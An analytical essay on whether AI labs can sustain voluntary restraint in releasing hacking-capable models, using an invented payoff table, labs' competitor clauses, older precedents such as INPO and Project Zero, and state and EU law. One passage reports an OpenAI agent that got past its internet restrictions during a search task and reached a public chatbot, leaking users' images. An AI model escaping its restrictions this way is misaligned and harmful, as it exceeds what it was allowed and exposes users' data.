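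Firefox is the best example of what defenders can do in a few months. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs in April, about four months before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, and browsers update automatically on most people's computers. Otherwise, some of those bugs would still have been there for anyone who downloaded the model to find. Fasano and colleagues make the same argument about Project Glasswing as a whole, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

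Restricted release helps much less where updates are slow. Power companies and factories may need to send someone to a site or plan a shutdown before installing a patch, and jyn points out that fixing the Linux kernel does not protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. For such organisations, a lab could do more good by paying engineers to install existing patches than by withholding its next model for another month. jyn favours keeping the most capable models limited to approved users, and thinks governments should fund repairs and require organisations to make them by a deadline.

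A delay could still become too short to be worthwhile. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days, almost exactly the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allow for installing a patch everywhere. If the lag in hacking ability fell to 64 days, maintainers would need to have a patch ready on the day they got the model.

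## When does voluntary restraint hold?

Until the lag gets that short, holding back a model still helps defenders only if every closed lab with an equally capable model does the same. A lab that sells first earns more, while most of the damage from attacks falls on other people. Felstead uses a 2019 definition from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called a race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem in which all the labs would be better off cooperating, but each believes it will gain by defecting. A small example with invented numbers shows when that belief is right.

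### Two labs with equal models

Suppose labs A and B finish equally capable models on the same day. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrict its model to vetted users for six months or release it to everyone. The amounts are in millions of dollars a month.

- If both restrict, each earns 100, mostly from older models.
- If both release, each earns 130.
- If only one releases, it earns 200 and the other earns 40.
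- Once anyone has released, attacks cost each lab 90, because hacked customers spend less and the labs' own systems come under attack.

The harm is the same whether one lab releases or both do, since an attacker needs only one model. Over six months, the labs end up with these totals (A's comes first):

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 600, 600 | −300, 660 |
| A releases | 660, −300 | 240, 240 |

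A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B restricts, A gets 60 more by releasing than by restricting. If B releases, A gets 540 more by releasing. A therefore releases regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 240 instead of the 600 it would get if both restricted.

The result depends on how much of the harm reaches the labs, written here as a monthly cost *h* to each lab. A lab that releases while its rival restricts gains 100 a month in sales and loses *h*, so restraint is stable only if *h* is above 100. Between 30 and 100, the labs face the dilemma in the table. Below 30, they face no dilemma because both prefer that everyone releases, even if attacks are costing hospitals and banks billions.

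Restraint is fragile even when *h* is above 100. Once one lab has released its model, the harm is done, and the other gains 90 a month by following. Each lab therefore needs to be confident that its rival will wait. A public promise or an outside auditor could provide that confidence, but confidence is not enough when *h* is below 100, because a lab that is sure its rival will wait has the most to gain by going first.

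### Adding an open-weight developer

Now suppose that an outside developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model after *L* months. From then on, both labs bear the cost of attacks whatever they do. If they have promised to restrict for the full six months, a lab that breaks the promise on the first day still earns an extra 600, but it causes extra harm for only *L* months. Restraint is stable only if:

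*h* × *L* > 600

With a lag of six months, *h* must be above 100, as before. With a lag of three months, it must be above 200.

The labs can avoid this problem by promising to wait only until an equal open-weight model appears. Breaking the promise then gains a lab 100 × *L* and loses it *h* × *L*, so the condition is again *h* > 100, however short the lag is. A restriction that ends this way is easier to keep than one with a fixed length, and defenders lose little because attackers have an equal model by then.

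In practice, the first lab to release also wins customers who stay. If that loyalty is worth a single sum *F*, restraint requires:

*L* > *F* / (*h* − 100)

With *h* at 150 and *F* at 200, restraint holds only if the lag is longer than four months. It would hold with the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for hacking ability, but not with the three months that Raschka measured for general ability. The inputs are invented, so the four-month threshold is not a forecast. But a shorter lag reduces the harm avoided by waiting without reducing the gain from releasing first, so if the lag is short enough, waiting is no longer worthwhile.

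### What the example leaves out

A reputation for caution can be worth money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". This probably works best for practices that job applicants can see and rivals can copy cheaply, and less well for restraint that means giving up months of sales.

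The harm in the table is shared, but liability lets a court penalize the lab that released the model without penalizing its rival. A penalty of just over $60 million would stop a lab from releasing while its rival waits, but it would have to exceed $540 million to keep a lab waiting after its rival has released. Victims would also have to show which model the attacker used, which is hard when several equally good ones are on sale.

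Fear of regulation has a similar effect. The government took Fable 5 off the market in June, and a lab that expects the same treatment will lower its estimate of the revenue from a launch.

The labs also face the same choice again with each new generation of models. If one releases without waiting and the other never restricts again, the first gains 60 once and then loses 360 in every later round. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as each round counts for more than about a seventh as much as the one before it. This condition is easy to meet, and the labs can sustain restraint by watching each other, without an agreement that competition law might prohibit. But a lab can see a rival's launch much more easily than it can tell that the rival has quietly loosened its filters. A lab might also believe that its next model will put it permanently ahead, in which case the later rounds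 hardly matter to it.

Real labs also have a middle option, releasing a model with safeguards, which keeps most of the revenue and avoids some of the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do this.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI has the clearest written rule for how to respond when a rival releases a high-risk system first. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the framework's April 2025 version, states that if another developer releases such a system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

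Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line when OpenAI published it. But a clause like this can support restraint, because a lab gains much less from releasing first if it knows its rival will match it. In the example, a lab that releases alone makes 660 because its rival can't follow for six months. If the rival can follow after one month, the first lab makes only 310, less than the 600 it would have made by waiting.

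OpenAI's threat to loosen its rules if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards works only on companies that sell access to closed models. Z.ai publishes weights for other reasons and would lose little if OpenAI followed through. Its GLM-5.3 is arguably already such a system, though OpenAI decides whether it counts. OpenAI could also easily stay more protective than a model with almost no working safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause containing this threat may change.

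Anthropic changed its policy more openly. The 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without such safeguards and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small. The February 2026 version went further. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes a passage warning that if one developer paused and others did not, "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan told Time it had not made sense to make "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

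GovAI explains that Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it only recommends to the industry, and that some of the recommendations used to be promises. One promise that remains unconditional is to keep at least its third level of protections, ASL-3, on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but this promise does not cover hacking. Since February, the policy has also included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors."

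How much the company gave up is debatable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant conceded that an early description of such pledges had not explicitly promised that a lab would pause alone. But they thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay as including the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying".

Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks also depended on what other developers did, though less obviously. Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which a model no longer does once a competitor's model can do the same thing. Both companies have since updated their frameworks, so this wording may not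 be current.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. They warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across companies over time, since each company would be comparing itself with others that had already loosened theirs. They also found that policies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, often without clearly stating who could veto a launch. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject does not fully explain the low scores.

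Under an older promise in OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, a competitor's progress would lead to more restraint. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it has not publicly applied the promise to anyone.

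### Has any lab held back at a real cost?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 and did not release a comparable model to the public until Fable 5, nine weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests. Anthropic was therefore in the worst position in the payoff table for several weeks, but it did not immediately respond with a general release of its own. This is the best example of a lab restricting a cyber-capable model while a competitor sold an equal one.

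It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by not offering the model to the public. The White House doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve even the users it planned to add, and if it could not supply the public, it gave up little by holding the model back. Nine weeks is also shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. CEO Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait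 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

OpenAI stopped some training in August after the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra. In September it paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the September pause followed several incidents. In one, an agent on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

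A lab's decision to stop after its own accident is easier to explain. The embarrassment and legal bills fall on that lab alone, so in the example's terms its private cost is already high. Attacks that strangers carry out with a product on general sale harm the lab much less. Also, all the training delays involved models that were not ready to sell. They show that labs will give up time, but not that they would withhold a finished model while software maintainers worked through a backlog.

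Another reason for caution, which Karpf (2026) raises in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slower race benefits whichever company is ahead. Amodei accepts that his Race to the Top works better for a leading company, and that staying in front speeds up the field. His claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" is plausible, but outsiders cannot check the amounts.

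There is no equally clear case of a lab releasing a cyber-capable model because a rival had. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview, but only for vetted users, and it does not appear to have announced any loosening under its competitor clause. Competition most clearly affected Anthropic's promises. Kaplan cited rivals' progress as a reason for not making commitments alone, and a lab that changes its rules in advance can later release a model without breaking them.

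### Three older systems of restraint

#### The 90-day deadline for software flaws

Security researchers used to argue about whether to publish the flaws they found or wait indefinitely for the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, settled on a fixed rule in 2014. The team tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after 90 days, even if no patch exists, with a short extension if one is nearly ready. By 2019, the team reported that vendors had fixed more than 95 per cent of the flaws it found by the deadline.

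The rule worked because Project Zero could enforce it without anyone's consent. Every vendor knew the date, and a vendor that ignored it faced public consequences. Project Zero also lost nothing by waiting, since it was not selling the flaw. A lab that holds back a model loses sales every week, and it cannot make a similar threat against a slow maintainer because releasing the model would hurt everyone who uses the software. Labs could still copy the public deadline by announcing that defenders will always get a set number of weeks before release. Customers and rivals would then at least notice when a lab gave defenders less time.

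#### Information-sharing centres

In 1998, a presidential directive encouraged the industries that run America's critical infrastructure to set up centres for sharing warnings about attacks. The banks opened theirs in 1999, and hospitals, power companies and others followed. A bank that receives a suspicious email can send the technical details to the centre, anonymously if it prefers, and other banks can block the sender within hours. Colour labels show how widely recipients may share each warning.

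Banks compete for customers, but they gain little when criminals rob a competitor, and the same criminals will probably target them next. Sharing information also takes little effort. The same conditions apply to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks, so its modest success is unsurprising. Sharing centres have the usual problem of members who take more than they give. More importantly, the centres have never asked a bank to stop selling a profitable product, so they are a poor precedent for joint decisions about releases.

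#### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest precedent for rivals policing each other. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO's teams inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The chief executives hear the grades at a meeting attended by their peers, but the public does not see them.

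Plant owners also faced financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. If any plant has a serious accident, federal law can also require the owners of every other reactor to contribute more than $100 million per reactor to compensate the victims. In the payoff example, this liability would raise *h* directly, because each company pays for its rivals' carelessness and so has a reason to stop it.

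The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up INPO's peer pressure with its power to close plants. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the plant's owner, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked after the regulator had shown that it would step in if peer pressure failed.

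The AI labs lack most of these conditions. Power companies mostly had regional monopolies, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. AI labs compete for the same customers, and foreign companies can publish models for Americans to download. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning is modelled on FINRA, which also depends on the state. The law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal regulator oversees it. Without compulsory membership, an AI version would be more like an information-sharing centre than like INPO.

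### What would bind the labs

Two American states and the European Union already have laws that apply to frontier developers. Amodei and OpenAI have proposed others.

| Measure | Does it reach release decisions? | Companies outside the Forum? | Foreign open-weight developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Indirectly. Developers must publish a framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, including xAI | In principle, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
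| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Indirectly, in much the same way, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Yes | In principle, with a similar size limit |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Yes. Signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the European Commission can order a model off the market | Yes, if they offer models in Europe | Yes on paper, but nobody can recall downloaded copies |
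| Amodei's outline for a federal law | Yes, through testing, audits and limits on the pace of development | Yes, if they build frontier models in the United States | No. He relies on chip export controls and talks with China |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity proposals | Only through safety and security requirements | Yes, including companies that host models | Partly, when an American company hosts the model |

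#### State laws

SB 53 has already had one useful effect. To comply with the law, Anthropic wrote the separate document that still covers offensive cyber risks. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU applies to covered models that the company has released. For the risk that a model circumvents human oversight, it also applies to some that the company uses only internally.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as one violation. In the payoff example, a lab would have to commit at least sixty violations before the fines offset the $60 million it gains by abandoning restraint. Companies also write their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep the wording vague. If a company's framework allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, the company can weaken its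 safeguards at that point and still comply with the law.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. As a result, neither law has a provision that would directly stop a release. Supporters of the changes valued having similar rules in both states.

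#### The European code

The AI Act is compulsory, but companies can choose whether to show compliance through the code. A company that does not sign the code must still satisfy the law in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to whether it belongs to the Forum.

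Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. A lab with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, enough in the example to make it hold back even after a rival had released. But the threat may not be credible. The Commission has little experience of judging frontier models, and a company can respond to a strict rule by releasing in Europe last, which would deprive European defenders of the model without keeping it from attackers elsewhere. The code also lets each signatory define acceptable risk, although the signatory has to justify its definition to the EU's AI Office.

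#### Proposals for a federal law

Amodei's November essay listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and rules on the overall pace of development. He wanted the law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

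This emphasis differed from that of a draft Anthropic bill that had leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) described the draft as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act. The draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

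Amodei also argued that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone would not make AI safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed on both points because he thinks liability does not give companies the right incentives by itself. The payoff example suggests one reason, which is that a lab deciding today heavily discounts a penalty that would arrive years later, and only if the victim can identify the model.

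The shared capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would also make rivals share the burden of caution. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company reasons that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, but if several labs apply the same rules, each knows what its rivals have to do. This would turn the dilemma in the table into a question of trust if someone enforced the rules, but the proposal did not explain who would.

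OpenAI accepted a larger role for the state in a separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It called for "government interventions that shift incentives" as well as collective action by the labs, and promised detailed proposals on pacing later. Its concrete proposals so far are about cybersecurity. It wants governments to require developers, model hosts, companies that build products on the models, and users to secure the systems they control.

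The duty on hosting services is the part most relevant to open weights. American law can do little about a file that Z.ai publishes in China, but many customers would rather rent an open-weight model from an American cloud company than run it themselves. A host can check accounts and monitor use much as a developer of closed models does, though the duty would not affect criminals who run models on their own hardware.

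#### Using chips to reach foreign developers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much stronger system. National regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model could be released, and could demand more safeguards first. A company that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate the advanced chips needed for frontier training. An international agency would inspect each country's regulatory system, and countries without an approved one could not import the chips.

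This is one of the few proposals that would put pressure on a foreign open-weight developer before it publishes anything. But it would need an agreement between governments that Belfield expects to take years or decades, and China would have to join or be unable to make enough chips of its own. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for it. Even chip controls that stopped the next enormous training run might not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in hacking, which Z.ai attributes to further training on a base model it already had.
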